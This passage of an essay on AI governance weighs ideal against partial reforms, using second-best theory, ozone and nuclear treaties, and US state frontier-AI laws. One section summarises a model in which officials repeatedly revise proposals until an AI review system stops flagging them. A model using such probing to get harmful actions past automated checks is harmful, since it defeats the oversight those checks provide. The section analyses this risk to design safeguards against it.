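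This argument is much stronger against some ideals than others. Wiens has in mind political philosophers' ideals, which usually involve a radically different society, sometimes centuries away. A national regulator with the power to stop the release of an AI model is a far more modest goal, and drug regulators already have a similar power over medicines. A reformer can reasonably judge its prospects over five or ten years. She will find it harder to know whether audits will still be a good way to control the AI systems of that time.

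Wiens admits that his method could also leave people with an arrangement that is better than the nearby alternatives but worse than more distant ones, and replies that limited foresight is a problem for everyone. That is fair, but his advice to leave room for later improvement is hard to follow without some idea of which improvements might be worth having. An ideal is therefore still useful as a list of options to keep open.

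### The theory of the second best

In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a proof that undermines a common defense of the Target View. The defense is that an unreachable ideal can still guide people, because they can get as close to it as possible.

Economists had already shown that perfectly competitive markets are efficient, meaning that no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Real markets are never perfectly competitive. A natural conclusion was that governments should make as many markets as possible meet the conditions for efficiency. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that this does not follow. In outline, and in the notation that Wiens uses, the proof runs:

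1. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the quantities of n goods. A function F(x₁, …, xₙ) measures social welfare, and a constraint G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 expresses the limits on what the economy can produce. Small changes in the quantities make only small differences to F and G.
2. Write Fᵢ for the extra welfare from a little more of good i, and Gᵢ for what producing it uses up. At the optimum, Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ for every good i. In other words, consumers would trade good i for good n at the same rate at which producers can switch from making one to making the other.
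3. Now suppose that something prevents this for good 1, so that F₁/Fₙ = k × G₁/Gₙ, where k is not 1.
4. Maximise welfare again, taking that failure as given. The condition for each other good becomes Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ × cᵢ, where cᵢ is a correction that depends on how changes in goods i and n affect the broken condition.
5. The correction is usually not equal to 1. So the best remaining outcome usually breaks the original conditions for the other goods too, even where the economy could still satisfy them.

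The corrections disappear only if F and G have a special structure that lets economists treat the goods separately, which would be surprising in an economy with thousands of products.

*Assessing Ideal Theories* (Wiens 2015) illustrates the result with a small economy. Apples cost $3 a pound to produce and sell for $3, while bananas cost $1 a pound to produce and sell for $1. A coconut costs $1.50 to produce but sells for $3 because a monopolist restricts the supply. Suppose the government can do nothing about the monopoly or the price of bananas, but it can tax apples.

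The ideal rule is that every good should sell at cost, so apples should be untaxed. That makes their price right relative to bananas, which are also untaxed, but too low relative to coconuts, which are taxed at 100%. People therefore buy too many apples and too few coconuts. A 100% tax on apples would fix that but make them too expensive relative to bananas. The best tax will usually be somewhere in between.

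Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, works out a similar case in which consumers value three goods equally. One good carries a 100% tax that nobody can remove, and another is untaxed. The best tax on the third good is then about 26%. Abolishing an existing tax of up to 61% on that good would leave people worse off, even though zero is the ideal rate.

### An example with audits

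Suppose a reformer's ideal for frontier AI combines mandatory audits, auditors independent of the companies, and a regulator able to stop a release. The table gives invented values for this ideal and four other outcomes.

| Option | Parts of the ideal it contains | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Audits, independent auditors and power to stop a release | 3 | 10 |
| Audits with independent auditors | 2 | 3 |
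| Audits alone | 1 | −2 |
| A liability rule | 0 | 4 |
| No reform | 0 | 0 |

Audits alone are worse than nothing because they give false assurance. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor will probably get a favourable report, and legislators and customers may relax when they should not. (Newsom also worried that SB 1047 could give false assurance, though for a different reason.) Independent auditors write more honest reports, but nobody has the power to act on an unfavourable one. The liability rule gives companies a reason to be careful by making them pay for the damage they cause. It is not part of the ideal, because this reformer would rather prevent harm than compensate for it.

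If she ranked bills by how many parts of her ideal they contained, she would prefer audits alone to the liability rule, even though audits alone score 6 points lower. The liability rule is the best option short of the ideal, yet it contains none of the ideal's parts. Moving toward the ideal does not steadily improve the outcome either, since the first part lowers the score by 2 points, the second raises it by 5 and the third raises it by 7. The value of each part depends on which others are in place, so she cannot give each part a fixed value and add them up.

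The example illustrates Lipsey and Lancaster's conclusion but does not follow from their proof, which deals with quantities that can change by tiny amounts. Wiens stresses this difference. Approximating an ideal obviously fails in some cases. In an example he takes from the philosopher Robert Goodin, someone who wants a new silver Rolls-Royce may well prefer a year-old black Mercedes to a new silver Ford. The theorem is more surprising because it covers cases where small changes have small effects, and where people would expect a nearly ideal option to be nearly as good as the ideal. A patient whose doctor prescribes an ounce each of two medicines may reasonably assume that half an ounce is better than none. Reformers often make the same assumption about regulation, for example that half an audit regime is better than none.

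This is not a reason to reject partial reforms in general. Audits with independent auditors are still worth 3 more than no reform, so if that were the only bill that could pass, the reformer should welcome it, at least on these numbers.

### How much the theorem rules out

Wiens shows that Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem applies when one of the ideal's own requirements will go unmet, whatever the cause. In the audit example, it applies if the regulator will never get the power to stop a release, but not merely because the industry is less honest than the reformer assumed. Philosophers have often misread the theorem as applying whenever the real world falls short of a theorist's assumptions. Rawls, for instance, assumed that citizens have a sense of justice, and since many people lack one, these philosophers conclude that we should not necessarily follow his principles.

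If there is good evidence that the whole ideal will eventually become law, the theorem is no reason not to aim for it, although some steps on the way may still make things worse. Without that evidence, we can't assume that the available reform closest to the ideal is the best one. Wiens went further in his 2014 paper and took the theorem as a strong reason to think that the best reachable world is *unlikely* to resemble an unreachable ideal. The weaker claim seems right, because Lipsey and Lancaster proved that the two can differ but not how often they do.

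The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks closeness to the ideal may still be a good guide if people measure it properly. He argues in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* that the theorem is about the ratios between things that trade off and interact, and that such things are unlikely to be good in themselves. Suppose people describe each outcome by how much it contains of the things that matter for their own sake, that these goods simply add up, and that more of each is always better. Then the best achievable outcome is also the closest to the ideal. In the audit example, nobody values audits for their own sake. If the reformer compared the options by how many people each would keep safe, the liability rule might be closer to her ideal than audits alone.

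Schwarz's assumption that the goods add up is disputable. Wiens, in one of his examples, instead multiplies freedom, equality and security, so a society that entirely lacks one of them has zero value, however much it has of the others. But even if Schwarz is right, his reply does not help a reformer much. Counting audits and regulators was attractive because she could do it by reading the bill. To measure closeness to the ideal in Schwarz's way, she must first estimate how much good each bill would do, and she can then rank the bills as Sen recommends, without mentioning the ideal.

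The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that reformers who know too little to make such estimates should stick to the ideal rules. Suppose the best tax on peanuts was zero, but because of a monopoly elsewhere, either a tax or a subsidy would now be better, and nobody knows which. Ng assumed that the damage grows faster the further the rate is from its best value. Moving the rate in the wrong direction would therefore do more harm than an equal move in the right direction would do good, so leaving it at zero is safest.

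Lipsey replies that Ng chose the wrong starting point, because real governments already tax peanuts, perhaps at 20%, and do not know whether the best rate is higher or lower. By Ng's reasoning they should leave the tax at 20%, so the argument favours the status quo rather than the ideal. Lipsey does not defend the status quo either, because he thinks Ng's assumption about damage cannot hold everywhere. It implies that a high enough tax on peanuts would reduce the whole community's welfare to zero. Without that assumption, ignorance does not favour any policy. In AI governance, this means that neither "when in doubt, follow best practice" nor "when in doubt, don't regulate" is supported, and people have to study the particular case.

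### A sure gain or a distant optimum

The philosopher Gerald Gaus, in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), asked when an ideal is useful as a guide. He pictured possible societies as points in a landscape, with similar societies close together and more just ones higher up. If the landscape has one smooth peak, people will reach the top by always going uphill, and Sen is right that they don't need to know where the top is. If the landscape is so rugged that similar societies differ wildly in justice, nobody can plan a route. An ideal is a useful guide only in landscapes between these extremes.

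In those landscapes, people also understand arrangements like their own much better than distant ones. So if the best nearby improvement lies in a different direction from the ideal, they must choose between a fairly certain gain now and a more distant optimum that may not be what they imagine. Gaus called this "the Choice". He objected that anyone committed to pursuing the ideal must sometimes ask people to put up with avoidable injustice for the sake of something uncertain.

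The audit example allows a rough calculation. Suppose the liability rule would lead to no further reform, while audits with independent auditors would have a chance p of leading quickly to the full ideal. The liability rule is worth 4. Audits with independent auditors are worth 3 + 7p, which is higher if p is more than 1/7, or about 14%. Starting with audits alone is worth −2 + 12p, which is more than the liability rule only if p is more than 50%.

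These thresholds depend on the value of the full ideal, which nobody can know well. If the ideal were worth 6 instead of 10, audits with independent auditors would need a 33% chance of leading to it. They would also need a better chance if the liability rule might itself lead to something stronger, or if the wait for the ideal were long. Judging whether a weak reform ever has a 14% or a 50% chance of leading to a strong one requires evidence from past reforms.

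The nearby gain is not always the better choice by this calculation, however. Here the reformer gives up only 1 point, so a fairly small chance of reaching the ideal is enough to make up for it. Gaus's objection is stronger when the sacrifice is large, or when the people who would go without protection in the meantime have no say in the decision.

### When better oversight becomes a weakness

*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) formally models a reform that helps at first but does harm if it goes too far. In the model, governments use AI to make administrative decisions. Officials surround the AI system with fixed criteria, standard procedures and records so that they can defend its decisions in court. Peterson calls this codification. A leader who wants to weaken the checks on the government may later come to power.

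This leader can break the rules openly, but good records make that harder. He can also look for harmful actions that pass review. If review is highly standardised, his officials can submit a proposal, see whether the system flags it, revise it and try again. A version that passes in one agency will probably pass in others. Peterson calls the boundary between what passes and what gets flagged the "alignment surface" (a term unconnected with the problem of aligning AI with human values). The chance that such a leader succeeds is:

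F = 1 − (1 − F₀) × e^(−μ), where μ = μ₀ + ηxs

F₀ is the chance that open abuse succeeds, x is how widely the government uses the system, and s is the degree of codification, from 0 to 1. η measures how easily insiders can exploit standard procedures, and μ₀ covers weaknesses unrelated to the system. Codification lowers F₀ and raises μ. Peterson assumes that each round of codification adds less deterrence against open abuse than the one before, while continuing to help insiders. The effect of further codification can therefore switch from protective to harmful, and it switches at most once.

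To see the size this effect can have, suppose that F₀ = ½(1 − s)², that μ₀ = 0, and that ηx is 0.5 in a government that uses the system moderately and 1 in a government that uses it twice as much. (These figures are only for illustration.) The leader's chance of success is then:

| Codification | Moderate use | Twice the use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Safest level | 32% (at s = 0.55) | 44% (at s = 0.27) |
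| Complete | 39% | 63% |

Complete codification is safer than none when use is moderate, although stopping about halfway would be better. If use doubles, it is worse than none.

Peterson's model has much the same structure as the coconut monopoly. Strong safeguards reduce η. They include limits on how many proposals officials can test, separation between the people who review proposals and those who carry them out, and quick remedies for abuse. With strong safeguards, a government can safely codify a great deal. If safeguards are missing and the government cannot add them, the best level of codification is lower, and a reformer who keeps pushing towards the ideal of complete and uniform procedures will make things worse.

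But the model also suggests how to avoid this problem, which the general theorem does not. Peterson splits codification into auditability, which helps outsiders check decisions, and standardisation, which makes the criteria the same everywhere. In the model, more auditability never raises the risk, while more standardisation never lowers it. The harm comes from reforms that increase both at once, as reforms often do. A reformer can therefore insist on auditable records and be more cautious about uniform criteria. She should also be careful at the start, because Peterson finds that even a later government acting in good faith may undo only part of an unsafe system when rebuilding it is expensive.

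Peterson does not test this theoretical model on data. The reversal also depends on the assumption that codification leaves many contested cases open to exploitation. If clearer rules settle enough of those cases, the reversal can disappear.

### Rules on paper and what people can do with them

Sen criticized judging a society by its institutions. He used the Sanskrit word *niti* for rules and institutions, and *nyaya* for the justice that people actually experience under them. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to AI policy in *Between Niti and Nyaya*. They ask four questions about any rule: who is affected, which harms are tracked, where can a person complain, and who has the authority to correct a mistake? A rule that answers only the first two gives the state information, but it doesn't give an affected person a way to complain or get a mistake corrected.

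Gaikwad and colleagues applied this to North Carolina. They interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council, five before and four after it released an AI roadmap in July 2026, and examined 49 AI governance documents from 19 states. For North Carolina's own AI systems, they found that duties to make the systems visible to the state were already in effect, while specific ways to challenge or correct an AI-influenced decision were only advisory. One state document directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but says it creates no enforceable right. They call this pattern visibility-first governance.

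Federal rules have changed in a similar direction. The US government first required agencies to list their uses of AI in 2020. A 2024 memorandum added notice, a right to opt out, human review and appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the lists, human oversight and appeal but dropped notice and the opt-out. Dropping notice made the right to appeal less useful, because a person can hardly appeal against the use of AI in her case if nobody has to tell her about it.

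Sen might object to how the framework measures nyaya. Gaikwad and colleagues look at whether a person has a way to complain and get a correction, because nobody can observe the outcomes of a policy that officials are still making. This is reasonable, but a right of appeal is itself a rule, and it may do little for people who lack the time or money to use it. The framework is a much more careful way of reading niti, but somebody will still have to find out later how many appeals succeeded.

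Gaikwad and colleagues also warn of "legitimacy before protection", the risk that inventories and a public roadmap will win people's trust before those people have any binding way to challenge a decision. This is close to the false assurance that made audits alone worth −2 in the example. They present the risk as a hypothesis and name milestones that could test it. North Carolina's roadmap assigns each missing protection an owner and a date, with the work scheduled for 2026 and 2027, so researchers will soon be able to check whether the protections were put in place and whether people's trust came first.

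## Whether a weak first reform leads to a stronger one

Supporters of SB 53 called it a first step. People who hold out for more often reply that a weak law will take the place of a strong one. Both claims are predictions, and it helps to put them in the same form. Let W mean that a weak reform passes, and S that a strong one passes in, say, the following ten years. The weak reform is a step if

P(S | W) > P(S | no W)

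and a substitute if the right-hand side is larger. The reformer in the audit example looked only at the left-hand side, which was enough because the example assumed that her alternative led nowhere. In real politics it usually isn't enough. A weak law with a 30% chance of leading to a strong one is still a substitute if the strong one had a 40% chance without it. (The weak law may be worth having anyway, for the good it does in the meantime.)

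In any one case, the weak law either passed or it didn't, so no one can observe what would have happened otherwise. The evidence has to come from theory, from experiments that vary the offer, and from comparisons between cases that differ in many other ways.

### How a first law changes the next fight

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics". Later scholars call this policy feedback, and it can make a stronger reform more or less likely to follow a weak one.

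A first law can help bring about a stronger one by creating an agency. Its staff learn how the industry works, collect new data, and have a professional interest in doing more. A law can also create expertise outside government. If companies have to describe their safety tests every year, people have a reason to develop the better tests that Zoe Lofgren found missing in 2024. And a law can create supporters. The US Social Security Act of 1935 left out farm workers, domestic workers and the self-employed. Congress brought most of them in during the 1950s, when the programme already had beneficiaries who voted. Companies can become supporters too, because a company that already bears the cost of a rule would like its rivals to bear it too.

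Lock-in works against reform because people and firms adapt to the first rule and then stand to lose something if a better one replaces it. During the Second World War, wage controls led American employers to compete for workers by offering health insurance, and Congress later confirmed that workers would pay no tax on it. Every president who has since wanted a national system has had to reassure millions of people who feared losing the cover they had. An AI company that has built its procedures, contracts and staff around one kind of safety report will likewise resist a law that requires a different kind, even if a company starting from scratch could comply with it at no greater cost.

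Lock-in also protects a good law from repeal. Colorado's AI law was easy to replace, perhaps partly because few companies had finished adapting to it and no consumer had used it.

A weak first reform also uses up attention that a stronger one would need. A legislature deals with only a few difficult technology bills in a session, and after passing one, its members can tell voters that they have acted. Donors and journalists also move on once a bill has passed. The form of this problem that researchers have studied in experiments is crowding out, in which a weak measure reduces support for a strong one.

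### Experiments on crowding out

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, asked whether companies can prevent strict laws by adopting mild rules of their own. In experiments, they tested how three groups that demand environmental regulation (voters, activists reached through the conservation group Audubon, and government officials) reacted to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules, most of all when every company in the industry had joined.

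Crowding out is more surprising among activists and officials than among people who pay little attention to an issue and take any sign of progress as good news. Activists and officials should be harder to satisfy, and a stricter law would also depend on their support.

Dana and Nadler (2019) write in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* that researchers had hardly studied whether voluntary rules change what voters want from the law. They argue that crowding out public regulation can benefit society in some conditions, because self-regulation saves some of the costs of a public system. The gains may be smaller than those from a law, and they depend on companies keeping their promises. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) use a formal model in which companies, activists and a regulator react to each other over time. They also find mixed effects,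 with the possibility of self-regulation saving administrative costs but causing delay.

Three behavioural scientists tested a different pair of policies in 2019. The strong policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton, and the weak one was a nudge that would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. A nudge steers people towards an option without forbidding any other option or charging for it. Participants imagined that they were policymakers. In the early experiments, some could adopt the tax or do nothing, while others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In later experiments, everyone decided on both policies, but the researchers varied the order.

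| Experiment | Participants | Tax support without the nudge, or before it | Tax support with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat of the first experiment | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Same, with the tax's costs stressed | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Costs stressed, energy nudge | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Costs stressed, retirement savings nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Carbon tax, order varied | 409 | 61% | 43% |
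| Higher social security tax, order varied | 401 | 59% | 41% |
| Policy school graduates, carbon tax | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| Policy school graduates, social security tax | 320 | 64% | 54% |

Support for the tax fell in every row but one. Chance could explain the smaller drops in the second, third and last rows, but the average drop across all the climate experiments was 0.30 standard deviations, which is modest but quite unlikely to be due to chance. The exception was a nudge about retirement savings, which had no effect on support for a carbon tax, so reluctance to adopt two policies at once does not explain the drops. Participants seem to have treated the energy nudge as a solution to the same problem as the tax. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

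Support for the carbon tax fell by 17 points even among the policy school graduates. Their average age was 47, and more than half had held a job that influenced public policy. They also rated the nudge as slightly more effective than the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more.

A final experiment with 757 people tested two ways to restore support for the tax. Support was 70% when participants considered the tax first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. It rose back to 72% when the team told people that the nudge would make only a small difference to total emissions, and to 73% when the team instead told them that the government could use the tax revenue to lower other taxes. Neither message reduced support for the nudge. So at least in this experiment, people could support both measures if they knew the nudge would have only a small effect.

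A 15-point drop in support matters politically only if the strong measure loses its majority. The tax kept its majority in the first experiment but lost it where support started at 61% or 59%. But legislators, not survey participants, vote on bills, and a bill can pass with minority public support if few people care about it.

These experiments are also better at detecting whether a weak policy displaces support for a stronger one than whether it eventually leads to one. They measure choices people make within a few minutes, with nothing at stake, before the weak policy is enacted. An agency needs years to learn its job and beneficiaries need years to organise, so nearly everything that could turn a weak law into a stronger one happens after the survey ends. Later research on related questions is more encouraging. Sparkman, Attari and Weber concluded in 2021 that drawing people's attention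 to their own green behaviour rarely lowers support for climate policy and can raise it. This differs from offering voters a weak policy, so the finding doesn't contradict the carbon tax results, but it is evidence against the idea that any small action uses up people's willingness to act.

### Ozone: two partial measures for the same chemicals

The usual example of a successful first step is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its mild original terms required industrial countries to freeze their production and use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and then cut both by half before the end of the century. Even with full compliance, chlorine would have kept building up in the upper atmosphere. But in 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996. Later agreements added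 other chemicals, and every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

The treaty made its rules relatively easy to tighten. Members had to review them against the latest science at least every four years. If members failed to reach consensus on faster cuts for chemicals already on the list, a two-thirds majority could adopt them. The new schedule would bind every member without another round of ratification. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join.

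Scientific findings and an industry decision also helped. Scientists had reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and in March 1988 an international panel found ozone loss over the northern hemisphere as well. That month DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them, expecting to sell the replacements. A stronger treaty might therefore have come even if the 1987 talks had failed, though probably not within three years, since governments would have had to start again without a secretariat, a membership or an agreed way of counting emissions.

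People who cite the protocol seldom mention that the United States had already banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978. Sprays were the use that ordinary people knew about, and public concern faded once they were gone. DuPont cut back its research on substitutes around 1980. Other uses, such as refrigeration, foam and cleaning fluids, kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production had recovered. The spray ban did good, but the next serious restriction came nine years later. Both measures involved the same chemicals, country and largest producer, so the nature of the problem cannot fully explain why the treaty led to further restrictions and the spray ban did not. The science and the design of the measures had both changed.

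### Nuclear weapons: a partial ban and a complete plan

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was closer to a substitute for a full ban than a step toward one. John F. Kennedy's government had wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but the talks broke down over inspections on Soviet soil. The United States asked for seven a year, while the Soviet Union offered no more than three. The two countries and Britain settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. Underground testing remained legal.

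The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had alarmed the public. Parents who had worried about contaminated milk had no similar reason to worry about explosions under the Nevada desert, and the protest movement shrank. To win over the military chiefs and the Senate, Kennedy had also promised a vigorous programme of underground tests. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before. A treaty banning all tests did not open for signature until 1996 and has still not entered into force.

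Whether this counts against partial reform depends on what would have happened without the treaty. Nobody in 1963 had a solution to the dispute over inspections. If a complete ban was therefore very unlikely anyway, the treaty did little to reduce the chance of one, and it left less radioactive fallout in children's milk. A partial reform may fail to lead to a stronger one without having prevented it. The treaty's defenders can add that it made later agreements easier, such as the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. But it is difficult to call the treaty neutral, because the promise of more underground tests that accompanied it created a programme, with laboratories and budgets, that later opposed a complete ban.

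In June 1946 the United States tried for a complete solution first. Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining. The authority could inspect any country, and no country could use a veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and the American stockpile destroyed before controls began. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan at the end of the year by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition kept it from going further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. International inspection came only with the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, and it was much weaker than Baruch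 had proposed.

The Baruch Plan is a single case in which asking for everything failed. Advocates of compromise sometimes use it to show that asking for everything gets you nothing, but that conclusion would require a modest agreement that Stalin would have accepted and kept while his scientists were already working on a bomb. Few historians think there was one. Baruch did make agreement harder by insisting on the veto clause, which an earlier American draft had left out, but that draft would probably have failed too.

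Three or four cases can illustrate mechanisms, but they can't show how often each one operates. People also remember these cases because of how they ended, which makes them a poor sample. The ozone treaty dealt with a product that a few companies made and could replace, whereas the nuclear talks were about the main weapon of two hostile powers. A common cause can also make any weak reform look like a step toward a stronger one. If public alarm is growing, it will produce a weak law first and a strong one later, even if the weak law contributes nothing.

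American states are a somewhat better comparison for AI because they share a legal system, face the same companies, and have been passing laws on the same subject within months of each other.

### New York: a stronger bill moves towards a weaker law

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The June version was closer to SB 1047. It prohibited a developer from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation.

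Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026), she and the leaders used California's law as their framework. The amendments, finished in March 2026, removed the release ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million, as in California. The June version had defined large developers by their spending on computing, but according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, the final version uses California's computing and revenue thresholds.

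So New York did narrow its law to match California's, and SB 53 weakened a stronger bill in the most important respect, the release ban. SB 53 gave Hochul a respectable alternative to signing or vetoing the legislature's bill. Newsom had no such alternative in 2024, because no state had yet passed a milder law for him to copy.

The amended act is more than a copy, however. It broadened one definition to cover harms to more than 50 people, whereas the version Hochul first signed covered harms to 100 or more, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. To operate a frontier model in New York, large developers must have a current disclosure statement on file and renew it at least every two years (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*). Most importantly, the act creates an office within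 the state's financial regulator and gives that office the power to make rules.

That office made its first full-time hire in September 2026. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported Hochul's suggestion at the time that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". SB 1047 had contained a similar duty. On 10 November the office opened an online portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027, the day the RAISE Act takes effect, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). New York is evidently still interested in regulating AI after passing the act. BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* describes new laws on children's use of chatbots and a further bill that would require more oversight of AI risks.

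Whether SB 53 saved or weakened the New York law depends on what Hochul would have done with the June version if SB 53 had not existed. She might have vetoed it, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047, or she might have signed something close to the original. President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI regulation only days before she acted, so she was also under pressure from opponents of state regulation. Her insistence on large changes makes it somewhat more plausible that SB 53 saved the law from a veto, but the same events fit both possibilities.

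### Illinois: the first annual audits

Illinois better supports the idea that a weak first reform leads to a stronger one. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It uses the same thresholds as California and New York, and most of its text follows theirs, but it also requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year, which no other state had done. The auditor checks whether the company follows its own safety framework. The full report goes to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, and the public gets a redacted summary (National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*). Incident reports are due within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

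SB 1047 would have required yearly audits, but Newsom vetoed it. Less than two years later, the Illinois Senate approved yearly audits in SB 315 by 52 votes to 5, and the House by 110 to 0. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported SB 315 throughout, as did Anthropic (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). TechNet, the trade association that had fought both California bills, still objected, arguing that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without any national standard.

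The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, answered that small specialist firms were already doing this kind of work and that the large accounting firms could do it too. That answer was not available in 2024. A first step is supposed to help in this way, as experts appear and an objection that used to be strong gets weaker. But SB 53 may not have done much to create those firms, since it requires no audits and had been law for only eight months when the Illinois bill passed.

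AI had also become more alarming. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that Didech mentioned an attack on a municipal water utility and Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had considered too dangerous to release to the public. The common cause problem applies here too, because the events of 2026 might have persuaded Illinois to require audits, or even something stricter, without SB 53. But lawmakers had a text that companies already accepted, so they could focus on a single addition. Pritzker's allies also estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, enough to set a national standard in practice.

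SB 315 is still much weaker than SB 1047. It has no release ban or shutdown requirement, and it caps fines at $3 million. Its audits compare a company's conduct with its own promises, so a company with a weak framework can pass easily. Lawmakers also moved the effective date for most duties from 2027 to 2028, which gives opponents time to seek a repeal or a federal law that overrides it. Illinois has shown that a legislature can add to a weak law, but it is too early to know whether the addition will survive.

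### A voluntary accord and its first deadlines

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes much closer to what Malhotra and colleagues studied. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. In the one-page document, the companies promised four layers of checks: controls to monitor their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest. Nobody can enforce these promises in court, although Trump called them "morally binding" (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). The accord names no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard's *US AI accord*), and the companies are to work out standards among themselves.

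Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that in June Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government would examine frontier models before release. The September accord moved in the other direction, towards what he called "self-policing". Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who are to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

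On 3 December officials met the accord's signatories and set deadlines, which Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists. By the end of 2026 each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance. These deadlines make the accord easier to check than it was in September, because outsiders can see whether a company has named an auditor. But the companies still decide what the auditor examines, and outsiders may not see the results.

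As written, the accord's promise of an auditor is close to the Illinois requirement, and it starts a year earlier. A supporter could argue that it prepares companies for compulsory audits. If the companies have working relationships with auditors by 2028, they will find it harder to claim that such audits are impossible. The accord's text allows for making its steps law: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

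The experiments suggest that the accord could instead weaken demand for a law. Voluntary rules reduced that demand most when every company in the industry joined. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting without signing, but the accord does cover the best-known American developers of frontier models. Mark Zuckerberg said that the leaders of "every major American lab" had made the commitment and that it should give people more confidence. In the carbon tax experiments, the weak measure crowded out support for the tax among people who had not heard how little the weak measure would do. A public that hears about the accord mainly from its signatories is similarly uninformed.

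### What separates a step from a substitute

The most useful thing to look for in a weak reform is whether someone can tighten it without winning the original political fight again. Members of the ozone treaty could speed up its cuts by a vote. Changing the 1963 test ban requires the consent of all three original parties, so any one of them can block a change. Under New York's RAISE Act, a state office can write rules within the act's limits. Under California's SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions and wait for the legislature to act. This makes the RAISE Act a better candidate for a first step toward a stronger law, even though it was weakened more before adoption. However, an office with one full-time employee may not write many rules, and if the industry came to dominate the office, it could use the same power to relax them.

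Whether a stronger reform follows also depends on whether people can still see the remaining danger. The spray ban and the test ban removed the part of the problem that ordinary people noticed and left the rest out of sight. Reporting duties should make the remaining danger more visible, but their effect depends largely on who reads the reports. New York exempts its incident reports from the state's public records law. Officials there will learn how often models cause trouble, but voters and legislators elsewhere may not. Illinois will at least publish summaries of its audits.

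A reform is more likely to lead to a stronger one if it puts some people in a position to gain from stricter rules. DuPont could gain from tighter limits on CFCs because it could sell replacements. Auditors in Illinois will profit from more demanding audits, but they will also profit from being lenient as long as the companies they audit choose and pay them.

The concessions made to pass a weak reform can also make a stronger one harder to achieve. Kennedy's promise of more underground tests protected the activity that a later treaty would have to stop. A federal AI law that overrode state rules in exchange for light national duties would similarly block the state legislatures where stronger versions have been appearing. SB 53 left other states free to legislate, and Illinois did so within a year.

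These features come from a handful of cases whose outcomes were already known, which makes patterns easy to find. They can also be used to predict what the accord will do, and its outcome is not yet known. The accord has no independent body that can tighten it and no duty to publish the auditors' findings, so it should tend to act as a substitute for stronger reform unless a legislature takes it over. That prediction will look too pessimistic if the signatories support making the auditor compulsory in 2027, and about right if they cite the accord as a reason to delay or override the Illinois audits before 2028.

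## When to accept an offer and when to hold out

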